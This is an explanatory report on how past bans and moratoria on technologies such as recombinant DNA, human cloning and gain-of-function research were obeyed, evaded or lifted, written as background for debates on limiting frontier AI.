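# How Past Prohibitions of New Technologies Were Enforced, Evaded or Reversed, and What They Imply for Frontier AI

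## What counts as prohibiting a new technology, and when has a prohibition worked?

Governments and scientists have several times stopped work on a new technology before it had hurt anyone. In 1974 a committee of biologists asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is genetic material spliced together from different sources. Governments have also outlawed human cloning, withheld funding from experiments that make viruses more dangerous, agreed by treaty not to use the weather as a weapon, and required companies to get a licence before selling strong encryption abroad. Most of these measures were meant to prevent a speculative harm, meaning one that people feared on theoretical grounds but nobody had yet observed. Some legislators and campaigners now want limits on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The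 older cases are the closest thing to evidence about how such limits turn out.

Here, "prohibition" means any rule or agreement that stops an activity, whether it is a law passed by a parliament or a promise made by a group of scientists. A moratorium, or pause, is a prohibition that its makers present as temporary. *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology* (Herzog and Parson, 2016) explains that anyone who designs a moratorium has to settle which activities it covers, who adopts it, who must obey it, and what ends it. This last element, the exit condition, can be a date, an event or a vote. Herzog and Parson collected eighteen proposals for a moratorium on climate engineering (deliberate large-scale changes to the climate) and found that most never explained what good the pause would do, or how.

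Some bans are called temporary but meant to be permanent. The physician Robert Cook-Deegan, in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a 1997 paper for the US commission then considering human cloning, observed that "moratorium" can mean "a ban I don't want to call a ban". One of his examples was federal money for research on human fetuses and embryos. Congress put its restrictions in bills that expire, because it funds medical research through such bills, but the sponsors wanted the restrictions to be permanent. Another ban, which began in 1980, needed no announcement. Federal regulations allowed the government to pay for research on in vitro fertilisation (IVF) only after an ethics board had reviewed the proposal, and officials let the board go out of existence, so no proposal could pass.

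### Who has to obey, and who can punish

A voluntary pause binds the people who accept it and anyone they can shame into complying. Herzog and Parson point out that a group that binds itself this way often has only moral pressure to enforce the promise. A scientist who breaks it may lose standing among colleagues but cannot be fined.

A funding restriction withholds public money from an activity but leaves it lawful for anyone who can pay for it another way. The funder enforces the restriction, and the penalties can be severe. For instance, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) covers gain-of-function research, which alters germs or toxins in ways that may make them spread more easily, cause worse disease or infect new hosts. A scientist or university that breaks the policy's rules on this work may lose current federal grants and be ineligible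 for federal life-science funding for up to five years. But the policy acknowledges in a footnote that only a further statute could stop the work at every American institution.

A funder can extend its rules to research it doesn't pay for by attaching the condition to the whole institution instead of the single grant. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, proposes this in a draft biosafety policy. According to NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), an institution that takes any NIH money would have to apply the policy to all research within its scope, whoever pays for the work. A university could hardly avoid this requirement, but a company that never applies for an NIH grant could ignore it.

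Statutes reach everyone in a country's jurisdiction, and courts can impose fines or prison. But statutes are hard to change, which Cook-Deegan illustrates with germ line gene therapy, the making of genetic changes that a patient's descendants would inherit. In the mid-1980s an NIH committee said that it "will not at present entertain" proposals for such work. British law did not let the country's licensing authority license genetic changes to the germ line, and Germany made the practice a crime. In 1995 researchers proposed a way to spare children a disease that passes through the mother's mitochondria, small bodies in the cell that carry a few genes of their own. The technique would change what later generations inherit, but it had little to do with the worries that had led to the bans. The American committee could have changed its position with an announcement, while the German parliament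 would have had to amend a criminal law. Cook-Deegan fairly treats the episode as a warning against premature bans, though a rule that officials can drop with an announcement gives little reassurance to people who fear the technology.

A treaty binds only the states that join it. Each member must control its own citizens through its own laws, and the other members can protest or retaliate if it doesn't. In 2013 the members of the London Protocol, an agreement on dumping at sea, adopted an amendment against "marine geoengineering", but Herzog and Parson note that neither the United States nor Russia belongs to the Protocol.

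An export control applies to anyone who sends listed goods, software or technical information out of the country. The government can prosecute an exporter who ships without a licence. People in the country may still make and use the product, and so may foreign firms that developed it independently.

### Obedience is not the same as effect

Four measures recur in the cases. Compliance is whether the people bound by a rule obey it. Evasion is getting around a rule that applies to you, by hiding what you do or exploiting the rule's wording. Leakage is the activity continuing lawfully among people or in places the rule does not cover. Durability is how long a prohibition stays in force and keeps its effect.

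Combining these into a single score would mislead, as the American restriction on IVF research shows. Cook-Deegan concluded that federally funded scientists had obeyed it. He knew of one possible exception, and the facts of that case were not public. IVF research continued at private centres, funded by patients' fees, donations and other non-federal money. Compliance was therefore nearly perfect while the activity grew, and hardly anyone needed to evade the rule because private work was legal all along. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, an advisory agency of Congress, found that the restriction had also removed federal officials' most direct means of influencing embryo research and infertility treatment.

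Whether the restriction failed depends on what its supporters wanted. Cook-Deegan says that lawmakers knew the private work would go on. If they wanted to keep taxpayers' money out of research that many voters thought immoral, they succeeded. The same kind of restriction would do little to protect people from a dangerous virus, which is just as infectious if it escapes from a private laboratory as from a public one. The 2026 gain-of-function policy partly addresses this problem by requiring institutions that take federal life-science money to report each year on any such work they do with other funds. The U.S. Government should then at least learn about some of the work that it can't yet forbid.

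(Even perfect compliance leaves open whether the rule held anyone back, or whether few people wanted to do the work in the first place.)

### Four ways to end

A prohibition may end because its exit condition has been met. Officials may also relax it in steps, let it lapse by failing to renew it, or abandon it under pressure before the original question is settled. American policy on fetal and embryo research includes examples of nearly all of these.

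In 1974 Congress suspended research on living fetuses until a national commission had given its advice. The health department wrote regulations based on the commission's report, and the suspension ended in 1975 as planned. Congress imposed another moratorium in 1985 while a new bioethics committee considered the matter. The committee lost its funding in 1989 without issuing a report. Congress lifted the restriction in 1993 without the committee's advice, after the newly elected President Clinton urged it to.

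In 1996, Congress added a new restriction by using a spending bill to deny money to research that destroys embryos. The rule would lapse if Congress left it out for a year, but lawmakers had included it in every annual bill for the health department by the time Herzog and Parson wrote, twenty years later. Presidents loosened the policy around it. George W. Bush allowed federal funding for work on existing stem cell lines in 2001, and Barack Obama extended the funding to new lines in 2009.

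Given this history, durability is a poor test of a moratorium's success. If scientists pause to work out safety rules and then do so, lifting the pause completes the plan. A moratorium that lasts for decades because its review board no longer exists is harder to consider a success, even for people who like the outcome. Durability is a better test of a prohibition that its makers meant to be permanent.

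### Three purposes a moratorium can serve

A prohibition's success has to be judged against its purpose, and Herzog and Parson built their study of twelve moratoria on that idea. By their account, no earlier study had drawn on more than two. Seven of the twelve came from diplomacy, including halts to commercial whaling and nuclear testing. The other five concerned science and technology: recombinant DNA, fetal research, human cloning, gain-of-function research and the European Union's approvals of genetically modified crops. Herzog and Parson sorted all twelve by what their backers were trying to achieve.

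Risk-management moratoria address a danger that may be severe, is poorly understood and isn't controlled by existing rules. The pause gives people time to study the danger and devise safeguards, so it has to stop the risky work without stopping the research that would measure the risk. It succeeds if the assessment is completed and produces workable controls, and if people outside the field trust the decision that follows. Insiders, the people doing the restricted work, may support such a pause out of real worry, and may also calculate that pausing voluntarily will prevent harsher restrictions. Herzog and Parson put the pauses on recombinant DNA and gain-of-function research in this category. They judge the recombinant DNA pause highly effective and the scientists' own pause on flu research much less so, because outsiders thought the researchers had been too easy on themselves.

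Principled-conflict moratoria arise where opponents think an activity is wrong whatever its consequences, so better safety data won't change their minds. Herzog and Parson's only pure example is fetal research. Success has no neutral definition in these disputes, since every month of the moratorium is a gain for one side and a loss for the other. The wider benefits Herzog and Parson find are modest. A pause may cool tempers, as they think happened in Europe, where violence over modified crops declined. It may also give scientists time to find an alternative that avoids the dispute, as when researchers developed sources of stem cells other than embryos. Herzog and Parson conjecture that insiders will never support a moratorium of this kind.

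Bargaining moratoria serve parties who already know their interests and want a deal. The pause stops each party from taking a tempting step that would wreck the talks. For example, drilling by either the United States or Mexico could have wrecked their negotiations over oil and gas that lay across their sea border. A bargaining moratorium succeeds if the parties reach an agreement, although Herzog and Parson also count cases in which the dispute fades. The pause on territorial claims in Antarctica has put off that dispute indefinitely.

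These are ideal types, and Herzog and Parson find that only seven of their twelve cases fit one cleanly. Human cloning is a mixture, because many opponents objected on moral grounds while the official case for restriction relied on health risks to the cloned child, which better technique could reduce. Herzog and Parson chose only moratoria that took effect, so their study can't show why other proposals failed to, and the verdicts on success are their own readings of published histories. The scheme is most useful for asking what a given pause was supposed to do.

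The twelve also don't include weather modification or encryption. The weather treaty is partly a bargain between rival states, but it has no end date. The encryption rules fit worst, because the US government wanted to keep a capability out of foreign hands for as long as it could and never offered the rules as a pause while it studied a risk.

None of the five cases below is entirely over. The NIH guidelines that grew out of the recombinant DNA pause are still a condition of its grants, according to NIH's (2026) comparison of the current rules with the draft that would replace them. American states disagree about modifying the weather. The Salt Lake Tribune's *As the West dries up* (2026) reports that Utah and other states are spending millions of dollars on cloud seeding, the release of particles into clouds to bring down rain or snow. The Federation of American Scientists' *Climate Permitting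 Works* (2026) describes a "vogue for bans" on intervening in the climate, and says Alaska is now turning away from bans in favour of close oversight.

| Technology | Feared harm | Instrument | Start | Present status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA: splicing together genetic material from different sources | Escape of a dangerous new organism from a laboratory | Voluntary pause, then conditions on federal grants | July 1974 | Pause over since 1975; grant conditions still in force, replacement in draft |
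| Human cloning: making a child with the same genes as an existing person | Deformity or early ageing in the child; damage to human dignity | US funding restriction, voluntary pauses, statutes in various countries and US states | March 1997 (US funding restriction) | Restrictions still in force; no US federal statute against it |
| Gain-of-function research: altering germs in ways that may make them more dangerous | A pandemic after an accident or a deliberate release | Voluntary pause, then US funding restrictions | January 2012 | Suspension of US federal funding since 2025; permanent funding ban on "dangerous" work issued in July 2026; no general ban on private work |
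| Weather modification: changing rain, snow or storms on purpose | Use as a weapon; harm to people and land downwind | Treaty against hostile use; statutes in some US states | 1977 (treaty) | Treaty in force; cloud seeding publicly funded in some US states and illegal in others |
| Encryption: scrambling messages so that only the intended reader can understand them | Loss of US intelligence as foreign governments and criminals hide their messages | Export control | Early Cold War; public dispute from the 1970s | Largely relaxed by 2000; some licensing and reporting rules remain |

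## Did biologists obey the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA, and why was it lifted so soon?

As far as anyone knows, biologists obeyed the pause completely. It ran from July 1974 to February 1975 and was short by design, because the scientists who proposed it had asked colleagues to wait only until the hazards could be contained or were better understood. Scientists at an international meeting agreed on precautions and ended the pause. The safety rules did not loosen much until reassuring evidence came two or three years later.

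Gene splicing depends on enzymes that cut DNA at particular sequences. One, EcoRI, leaves "sticky ends" that join to any other DNA that EcoRI has cut. A biologist can use it to attach a gene, such as one from a frog, to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy as they multiply. A bacterium that takes up the plasmid soon has millions of descendants, all carrying the frog gene. In the 1970s the bacterium was usually *Escherichia coli* (E. coli), which also lives in the human gut and can trade genes with germs that cause disease. Biologists worried that an altered strain might infect a laboratory worker and spread, carrying antibiotic resistance or a cancer-causing gene with it.

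### How the pause began

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University, was planning to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into E. coli. Robert Pollack, who taught a summer course that Mertz attended, telephoned Berg to object, and Berg postponed the experiment. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) shows that because Berg's laboratory stopped alone, others cloned spliced DNA first. In 1972 Mertz and a colleague found an easy way to splice DNA with EcoRI. She made the hybrid molecules but sterilised them instead of putting them into bacteria. Stanley Cohen, whose laboratory was down the hallway, and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) then used the method on plasmids and became the first to clone spliced DNA. Later in 1973 another of Berg's students,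 John Morrow, helped them put frog DNA into E. coli, and Berg found out afterwards.

The move towards a collective pause began in June 1973 at a Gordon Conference, an informal summer meeting for researchers. After Boyer described his work with Cohen, two researchers from Cambridge, England, asked for a discussion of the hazards. The next morning the remaining attendees talked for about half an hour and voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences for a committee. The chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, put the request in a letter, which the journal *Science* printed in September. The Academy asked Berg to lead the committee. This account comes from *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* by Donald Fredrickson, who directed NIH during much of the dispute (Fredrickson, 1991).

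Berg and six colleagues met for a day in April 1974. Their appeal, which historians call the Berg letter, appeared in July over eleven signatures, including Boyer's and Cohen's. Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment:

- Type 1 was the making of new plasmids that might give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to produce toxins, that those bacteria did not already have. It also included plasmids with new combinations of resistance to medically useful antibiotics, unless the combination already existed in nature.
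- Type 2 was the joining of DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to plasmids, other viral DNA or anything else that copies itself.

Because many animal cells contain sequences that also occur in tumour viruses, the signatories asked scientists to weigh carefully any plans to put ordinary animal DNA into bacteria, as Morrow had done, but they did not ask anyone to stop. They asked NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting early in 1975. The deferral would last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or developed adequate ways to stop the molecules spreading. The signatories admitted they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

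### Asilomar ends the pause

About 150 scientists, about sixty of them from outside the United States, met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast, from 24 to 27 February 1975. Sixteen reporters attended after promising to file no stories until the meeting ended.

Nobody had the data to say how dangerous the work was, and Fredrickson points out that the suspended experiments could have supplied it. When James Watson, who had signed the Berg letter, called for an end to the pause on the second day, Singer asked him what had changed in six months. Very little had changed about the hazards, but the scientists had a new idea for containing them, which the British biologist Sydney Brenner promoted hard. Existing precautions relied on walls, airflow and careful technique. Brenner wanted biologists to also breed bacteria, viruses and plasmids that could not survive outside the laboratory.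 One group stayed up that night and had a design on paper for a safer virus by morning.

On the third evening a panel of lawyers explained who might be liable if somebody fell ill. The organisers then worked through the night on a statement. In the morning Brenner proposed a vote on whether to end the pause and let work proceed with safeguards, and people across the room raised their hands. The full statement passed with only four or five people against it, including Watson and Cohen. Cohen protested that he could not support wording he hadn't seen.

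The meeting therefore satisfied the Berg letter's condition for ending the pause by its second route, containment, without settling how large the hazard was. Some scientists and officials thought this was a blunder. Herzog and Parson, who class the episode as a risk-management moratorium, note that when the conference ended the pause, it still barred cultures of more than ten litres and experiments with DNA from highly dangerous germs. NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee met the next day and adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules for government-funded laboratories.

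### Strict rules, then looser ones

In June 1976, NIH issued its own guidelines, which matched each class of experiment with a level of physical containment and a level of biological containment (National Library of Medicine, *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*).

| Level | What it required |
|---|---|
| P1 | Standard microbiological practice |
| P2 | A few extra precautions, such as not creating airborne droplets |
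| P3 | The whole laboratory at lower air pressure than its surroundings, so that air leaks in and not out |
| P4 | Airlocks, protective clothing and showers on leaving, as for the most dangerous known germs |
| EK1 | The standard laboratory strain of E. coli, K-12, which is unlikely to colonise the human bowel |
| EK2 | A weakened K-12 strain, of which about one bacterium in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory |
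| EK3 | An EK2 strain whose safety researchers had checked by feeding it to animals |

NIH chose guidelines over binding regulations partly because it could issue and change guidelines quickly. It began revising them within months, but according to Fredrickson, it did not relax the substance of the Asilomar agreement until the end of 1978.

Several findings supported the change. At a 1977 conference in Falmouth, scientists concluded that gene splicing was unlikely to turn E. coli K-12 into a dangerous gut germ. Researchers also showed that organisms exchange genes in nature. The discovery of introns, stretches of DNA that interrupt the genes of higher organisms, eased concern further. Bacteria cannot process introns, so they probably could not make working proteins from most natural animal genes.

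Experience also suggested that the risk was low. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) reports that in February 1978 Berg drafted, but never published, a sequel to his letter in which he counted more than 250 studies with recombinant molecules and no sign of harm to people or the environment. This was weaker evidence than the work on K-12 and introns, because 250 uneventful studies, many of them under containment, can't rule out a rare disaster. In January 1980 NIH moved nearly all recombinant DNA experiments to the lowest level of containment. By 2016, when Herzog and Parson reviewed the record, biologists had done millions of such experiments without a hazardous incident.

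### Who broke the rules?

Cook-Deegan found no known violations during the voluntary phase of the pause, and the National Library of Medicine calls the pause "universally observed". Herzog and Parson agree, though their source is Berg's own recollections. No inspectors visited laboratories to check. Still, some scientists gave up work they wanted to do. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama pledged to stop Type 1 experiments he had already begun, and David Baltimore set aside studies of polio.

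Biologists may not always have kept such promises. In the early 1970s Andrew Lewis, an NIH virologist, persuaded the agency to share certain hybrid viruses only with researchers who signed a memorandum on precautions. According to Fredrickson, a number of them failed to honour it. It was harder to benefit from breaking the pause, because scientists earn credit by publishing first, and publishing a forbidden experiment would have revealed the breach.

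Once NIH had written rules, the record becomes less clean. Cook-Deegan describes two violations and one false alarm.

The first violation happened at UCSF during the race to clone the insulin gene. In January 1977 the NIH committee provisionally approved a new plasmid, pBR322, but laboratories could not use it until the NIH director had certified it. Boyer telephoned the news to his laboratory, where a colleague told Axel Ullrich, a German researcher who had been in the country for six months. Ullrich thought the approval meant he could use the plasmid, and he started cloning the rat insulin gene. Peter Seeburg, also at UCSF, did the same with the gene for rat growth hormone.

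Ullrich's group learned on 4 February that NIH had not certified the plasmid. According to Yi, they kept studying the clones and showed that one contained the insulin gene. Ullrich destroyed the bacteria on 19 March, after his department chair discussed the matter with NIH's deputy director. He then repeated the work with another plasmid, pMB9, which NIH certified in April. UCSF announced the result at a press conference in May and did not mention the breach. *Science* revealed it on 30 September. The Senate held hearings, and UCSF and NIH investigated, but neither punished anyone.

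The breach probably endangered nobody. Tests in May 1977 found that pBR322 in weakened bacteria was among the safest systems available, and NIH certified it in July. Cook-Deegan considers the replacement plasmid less safe than pBR322. The University of California later sued the drug company Eli Lilly for infringing its insulin patents, and Lilly argued that the UCSF scientists had knowingly used an uncertified plasmid and misrepresented what they did. In December 1995 a federal judge ruled against the university and cast doubt on what the 1977 investigations had found. The university appealed, which led to the Federal Circuit's *The Regents of the University of California v. Eli Lilly and Company* (1997). Lilly won, according to its own lawyers in Finnegan's *With hundreds of millions of dollars at stake in revolutionary technology*. The parties also disputed whether Lilly had infringed the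 patents, so the university's defeat shouldn't be read simply as a late penalty for breaking the guidelines.

The false alarm concerned Charles Thomas of Harvard Medical School, who had helped to write the guidelines and openly called the dangers imaginary. The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, learned through a freedom of information request that NIH had no formal agreement on file for his experiments. NIH suspended his recombinant DNA grants for five months while it and Harvard investigated. They found that Thomas had misled Harvard's safety committee about why his grants were late, apparently to make it act faster, but that his laboratory had always followed the rules. The agreement was missing because of bureaucratic confusion, for which Harvard, NIH and Thomas shared the blame.

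Martin Cline's violation was deliberate. Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), wanted to treat inherited blood disorders by adding genes to patients' cells. UCLA's ethics board consulted four outside experts, who all thought the experiment was premature. In July 1980, before the board had decided, Cline treated one patient in Israel and another in Italy. He told both patients he would not use recombinant DNA, then used it. The board rejected his proposal the day after the Italian treatment.

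NIH heard rumours and wrote to UCLA in September, and the *Los Angeles Times* first reported the story in October. Cline resigned as head of his department, and NIH ended several of his grants. For three years he also had to attach the investigators' report to new applications for NIH money. Cook-Deegan regards the breach of the rules protecting patients as by far the more serious offence. Other treatments kept both patients alive for more than a decade.

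These cases came to light through a journalist, a campaign group and gossip within the profession. NIH's office for recombinant DNA admitted that it was "desperately understaffed". It could punish violations it knew about, but the small number of known breaches doesn't show that there were no others.

### Why biologists obeyed

Biologists probably obeyed the 1974 pause because many of them were worried, and because it covered a limited set of experiments and was likely to end within months. They also knew that their own colleagues would decide at an upcoming meeting how work could resume. Cook-Deegan compares the pause to racing drivers holding position under a caution flag, and doubts that the drivers would have accepted a permanent limit on their engines. People often credit fear of legislation, but this can't explain obedience to the pause itself, since Congress had only two bills before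 it in March 1977, two years after Asilomar.

The field was also small, and the people who called for the pause controlled some of its supplies. Boyer's laboratory was a major source of EcoRI, and Cohen had the most useful plasmid. Berg received many calls from scientists who wanted materials, sometimes for what he called "horror" experiments. A newcomer who wanted to ignore the letter might well have had to ask one of its signatories for materials.

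Money mattered more after 1975, because NIH funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects and could withdraw its support, as Thomas and Cline discovered. By then, scientists did have reason to fear that outsiders would take over.

The first serious challenge came from Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard wanted to build a containment laboratory. The city council held a hearing on 23 June 1976, the day NIH issued its guidelines. Mayor Alfred Vellucci suggested that scientists might create a monster. Two weeks later the council voted for a three-month moratorium and a review board of residents, who included a nun, an engineer and a community activist. The board visited laboratories and heard more than 100 hours of testimony. The council followed its advice early in 1977, lifting the moratorium and writing the NIH guidelines into city law, the first such law in the country.

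Members of Congress had introduced sixteen bills by 1978. One would have allowed fines of up to $50,000 and imprisonment, and Senator Edward Kennedy wanted a national commission, with a majority of non-scientists, to license laboratories. None of the bills became law. Scientists lobbied hard against them, the feared accidents did not happen, and Kennedy eventually dropped his own bill. The UCSF scientists' silence may also have helped self-regulation survive, because the public learned of their breach six months late. Cook-Deegan thinks that news of it in the spring of 1977, when Congress was most eager to act, might have led to much stricter regulation.

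### Why private firms went along

Companies that took no NIH money could legally have ignored the guidelines. Most adopted them anyway. Herzog and Parson attribute this to the same bills, since firms wanted to look prudent and avoid tighter laws. Complying was also getting easier as NIH relaxed its requirements.

Some firms found profitable ways to work within the rules. Cloning the natural human insulin gene required a P4 laboratory, and hardly any existed. Boyer, who had founded Genentech in 1976, arranged for chemists to build an artificial insulin gene instead. The guidelines were aimed at unknown fragments of animal and viral DNA, so the artificial gene was exempt from the strictest requirements. In 1978 Genentech's scientists and their partners used it to become the first to produce human insulin in bacteria. Yi presents this as a way round the regulations, which it was, but it also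 reduced the hazard, since a gene that chemists have assembled piece by piece is much less likely to contain a hidden virus. In this case the restriction pushed a company towards a safer method.

### What the critics say

Luis Campos, a historian who helped organise a fiftieth-anniversary meeting at Asilomar, told Michigan Public (2025) that the original meeting had become "legendary". Much recent scholarship is meant to correct the legend.

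One complaint is that the organisers defined the problem too narrowly. Baltimore opened the 1975 conference by saying it would not discuss weapons or the genetic engineering of human beings. The organisers considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who wanted to talk about eugenics and about who controls research, but did not. The historian Susan Wright, in an email published in *spineless again*, the newsletter of the campaign group Biosafety Now, argues that the narrow scope was deliberate. In her account, NIH had already decided to develop voluntary safety controls, and harder questions would have interfered with that plan.

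Baltimore's reason was that ethical and political disputes might obscure the technical ones. The 2025 anniversary meeting gives his view some support. According to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, it drew more than 300 people from many professions and included biological weapons on the programme. *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, written by participants for the Los Angeles Review of Books, found that so broad an event could not have a single focused debate like the one in 1975. The meeting produced 27 separate "entreaties", or appeals, on how to govern biotechnology. The comparison is a little unfair, because nobody in 2025 was waiting for permission to restart an experiment. The narrow agenda in 1975 made agreement possible, but it left the weapons question for others to deal with.

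Critics also object that the scientists were deciding how to regulate their own research. Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers at Asilomar, told them that weighing the risks against the benefits was a decision for society and that they were not competent to make it. Hurlbut (2025) argues in *Taking responsibility* that Asilomar's real legacy is this model of self-regulation, which can win public acquiescence for a while but has bred distrust in the long run.

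Despite their self-interest, however, the scientists wrote stricter rules than later evidence justified, and Watson came to call the whole affair "hopelessly overblown". Baltimore still thinks things would have gone much worse without it. Laypeople in Cambridge reached a broadly similar answer, although they began from rules the experts had already written. Hurlbut's criticism is stronger as a point about legitimacy, because people may reasonably want a say in a risk they share, even if the experts have judged it well.

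Stanford's decision to apply for a patent in November 1974, in the middle of the pause, is harder to defend. Cohen had described his and Boyer's method to the university's licensing office in June, a month before the publication of the Berg letter, which both men signed. Morrow and another of Cohen and Boyer's co-authors refused to sign away their claims as inventors. Berg worried that publicity would derail the discussion of safety at Asilomar, where most people did not know about the application.

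Stanford's patent application did not break the pause, because the pause covered certain future experiments and Cohen and Boyer had done theirs in 1973. Cohen said that he would not profit personally. Stanford later argued that a patent would serve the public by letting the university require companies that licensed the method to follow the NIH guidelines. But Niels Reimers, who ran the licensing effort, had privately conceded in August 1974 that the main safeguard was the conduct of scientists, not the patent. In June 1976, after colleagues had criticised him in public, Cohen told Reimers he would not object if Stanford dropped the application.

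## Have the bans on cloning human beings ever been broken?

The bans on cloning human beings have probably never been broken. Two groups have announced cloned babies, but neither let an independent laboratory compare a child's DNA with that of the supposed original. A third researcher has described failed attempts. Scientists have cloned human embryos for research, which is legal in some places. The scientist He Jiankui broke a closely related rule in 2018 by editing the genes of embryos that became children.

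### How cloning works, and how often it fails

Nearly all the laws were written with somatic-cell nuclear transfer in mind. In this method, a researcher removes the nucleus, which holds almost all of a cell's genes, from an egg and replaces it with the nucleus of a body cell, such as a skin cell. An electrical pulse or a chemical then makes the egg start dividing as if a sperm had fertilised it. The resulting embryo has the same nuclear genes as the person who gave the body cell.

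Reproductive and research cloning use the same laboratory steps until the embryo is five or six days old, when it is a hollow ball of cells. In reproductive cloning, a doctor would then put the embryo into a woman's womb in the hope of a birth. In research cloning, a scientist takes out its stem cells, which can grow into any type of tissue, and usually destroys the embryo in the process. A law against the technique therefore stops the research too, while a law against only cloned babies lets scientists keep improving the first half of the procedure for making one. Legislators have argued since 1997 about which kind of law to pass.

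The Scottish team that cloned Dolly the sheep began with 277 reconstructed eggs and got one lamb. Cloning monkeys took two more decades, and the main successes came from a group of laboratories in China.

| Clone and year announced | Source of the nucleus | Embryos transferred | Surrogate mothers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly the sheep, 1997 | Adult udder cell | 29, from 277 eggs | 13 | One lamb |
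| Crab-eating macaques, 2018 | Fetal cells | 79 | 21 | Two healthy infants |
| Crab-eating macaques, 2018 | Adult cells | 181 | 42 | Two infants, both dead within two days |
| Rhesus macaque, 2024 | Fetal cells | 11, from 113 embryos | 7 | One male, healthy after two years |

Most clones die because the egg has only hours to reset the chemical marks that controlled which genes the nucleus used in its original skin or udder cell. The placenta often fails as well. For the 2024 rhesus monkey, the researchers moved the clone's inner cells into an ordinary embryo, which supplied a normal placenta.

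Scientists have cloned human embryos, but nobody has published evidence of a pregnancy from one. In 2013 a team at Oregon Health & Science University became the first to obtain stem cells from cloned human embryos. In 2025 researchers there used the same technique, nuclear transfer, to turn skin cells into eggs, which they fertilised with sperm. About nine per cent of the fertilised eggs grew into hollow balls of cells, but these had the wrong chromosomes.

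### The rules after Dolly

Ten days after the Dolly announcement in February 1997, President Clinton barred federal funding for cloning human beings. He asked privately funded researchers to hold off and gave the National Bioethics Advisory Commission ninety days to report. The order probably changed little by itself, because Congress already denied federal health money to research that created human embryos. Cook-Deegan, writing for the commission, suspected that the person a ban would need to stop might be "an egocentric billionaire", and considered the funding bans on fetal research a poor model for stopping all cloning.

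The voluntary pause did reach private laboratories. The Biotechnology Industry Organization, a trade body, immediately announced a moratorium until the commission reported, and several scientific societies later adopted five-year pauses. Herzog and Parson note that the trade body also asked Clinton to oppose hasty laws that might ban useful work on human cells. None of its members sold human cloning, and they accepted the moratorium to protect the cell work, which many hoped to turn into products.

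The commission called reproductive cloning "morally unacceptable". But its members could not agree on the ethics, so they relied mostly on the health risks to the child. They recommended a narrowly worded law that would last three to five years, and Clinton proposed one lasting five years.

In January 1998 Richard Seed, a Chicago physicist, said he would clone humans before Congress could forbid it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) responded by claiming jurisdiction, which would make any attempt without its approval illegal. Herzog and Parson found that nobody had challenged this claim by 2016. The claim only partly addresses moral objections, because the FDA judges whether treatments are safe and effective, and cloning might one day be both.

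Some senators proposed a bill, S. 1601, that would have made it a crime to create any human embryo by nuclear transfer, for research or for birth. Drug companies, medical organisations and research groups campaigned against it, arguing that the FDA and the voluntary pauses gave enough protection, and opponents blocked it with a filibuster. The House of Representatives passed similar bans in 2001 and 2003, but the Senate passed neither. Legislators disagreed about cloning embryos for research, though hardly any defended cloning babies. Supporters of a full ban would not accept one that covered only cloning for birth.

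Individual states filled part of the gap. California banned reproductive cloning for five years in 1997 and made the ban permanent in 2002, but it allows research cloning. Michigan's 1998 law forbids both. Cloning an embryo for research can be illegal in one state and eligible for a public grant in another.

A 1998 protocol to the Council of Europe's convention on human rights and biomedicine forbids making a human being genetically identical to another, living or dead. It binds only the countries that ratify it, and neither Britain nor Germany has signed the underlying convention. The protocol also lets each country define "human being". The Netherlands declared that it interpreted the term as someone who has been born, which excludes research embryos.

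UN members had the same argument as Congress. France and Germany proposed a treaty against reproductive cloning in 2001, while the United States, Costa Rica and others insisted on banning research cloning as well. Neither side gave way, so governments settled for a non-binding text. The General Assembly adopted the *United Nations Declaration on Human Cloning* (2005) on 8 March by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. Its legal committee had approved the text a month earlier by a smaller margin, 71 to 35 with 43 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Legal Committee Recommends UN Declaration on Human Cloning to General Assembly* (2005).

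The declaration asks states to ban human cloning in all its forms "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity" and with protecting human life. Governments that oppose research cloning can read this as a total ban, while those that support it can argue that it is compatible with human dignity and continue to allow it. Britain's ambassador complained of "an ambiguous declaration", according to the Progress Educational Trust's *UN adopts non-binding human cloning ban*. Many Islamic states abstained, reportedly because they saw no consensus on whether embryonic stem cell research was legitimate medicine or the destruction of life. Almost every government opposes cloning babies, but no worldwide treaty bans it because too many governments insisted on a wider ban.

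### Laws that missed their target

In 1990, Parliament required a licence for work on human embryos, which was meant to let Britain's regulator stop reproductive cloning by refusing to license it. But ICLR's *R (Quintavalle) v Secretary of State for Health* (2003) records that the Act described an embryo as a "live human embryo where fertilisation is complete". Cloned embryos are made without fertilisation, so the Act's wording appeared not to cover them.

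The Pro-Life Alliance, a group opposed to embryo research, took the government to court over regulations that allowed research cloning. On 15 November 2001 the High Court agreed that the Act did not cover embryos made without fertilisation. Klotzko's *A Cloning Emergency in Britain* explains that the ruling removed the legal basis for research cloning, but also the means of preventing reproductive cloning. Anyone could then have tried to clone a baby in Britain without a licence.

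Parliament closed the gap in under three weeks. The Human Reproductive Cloning Act, which became law on 4 December, made it a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison to place in a woman an embryo created other than by fertilisation. The Court of Appeal unanimously reversed the original ruling on 18 January 2002, according to the minister's answer in Hansard (2002). In 2003 the House of Lords confirmed that the 1990 Act had always covered cloned embryos, as the government had assumed, according to the Progress Educational Trust. Nobody is known to have used the gap. Parliament could move so quickly because its emergency Act dealt only with implantation and left the dispute over research to the courts.

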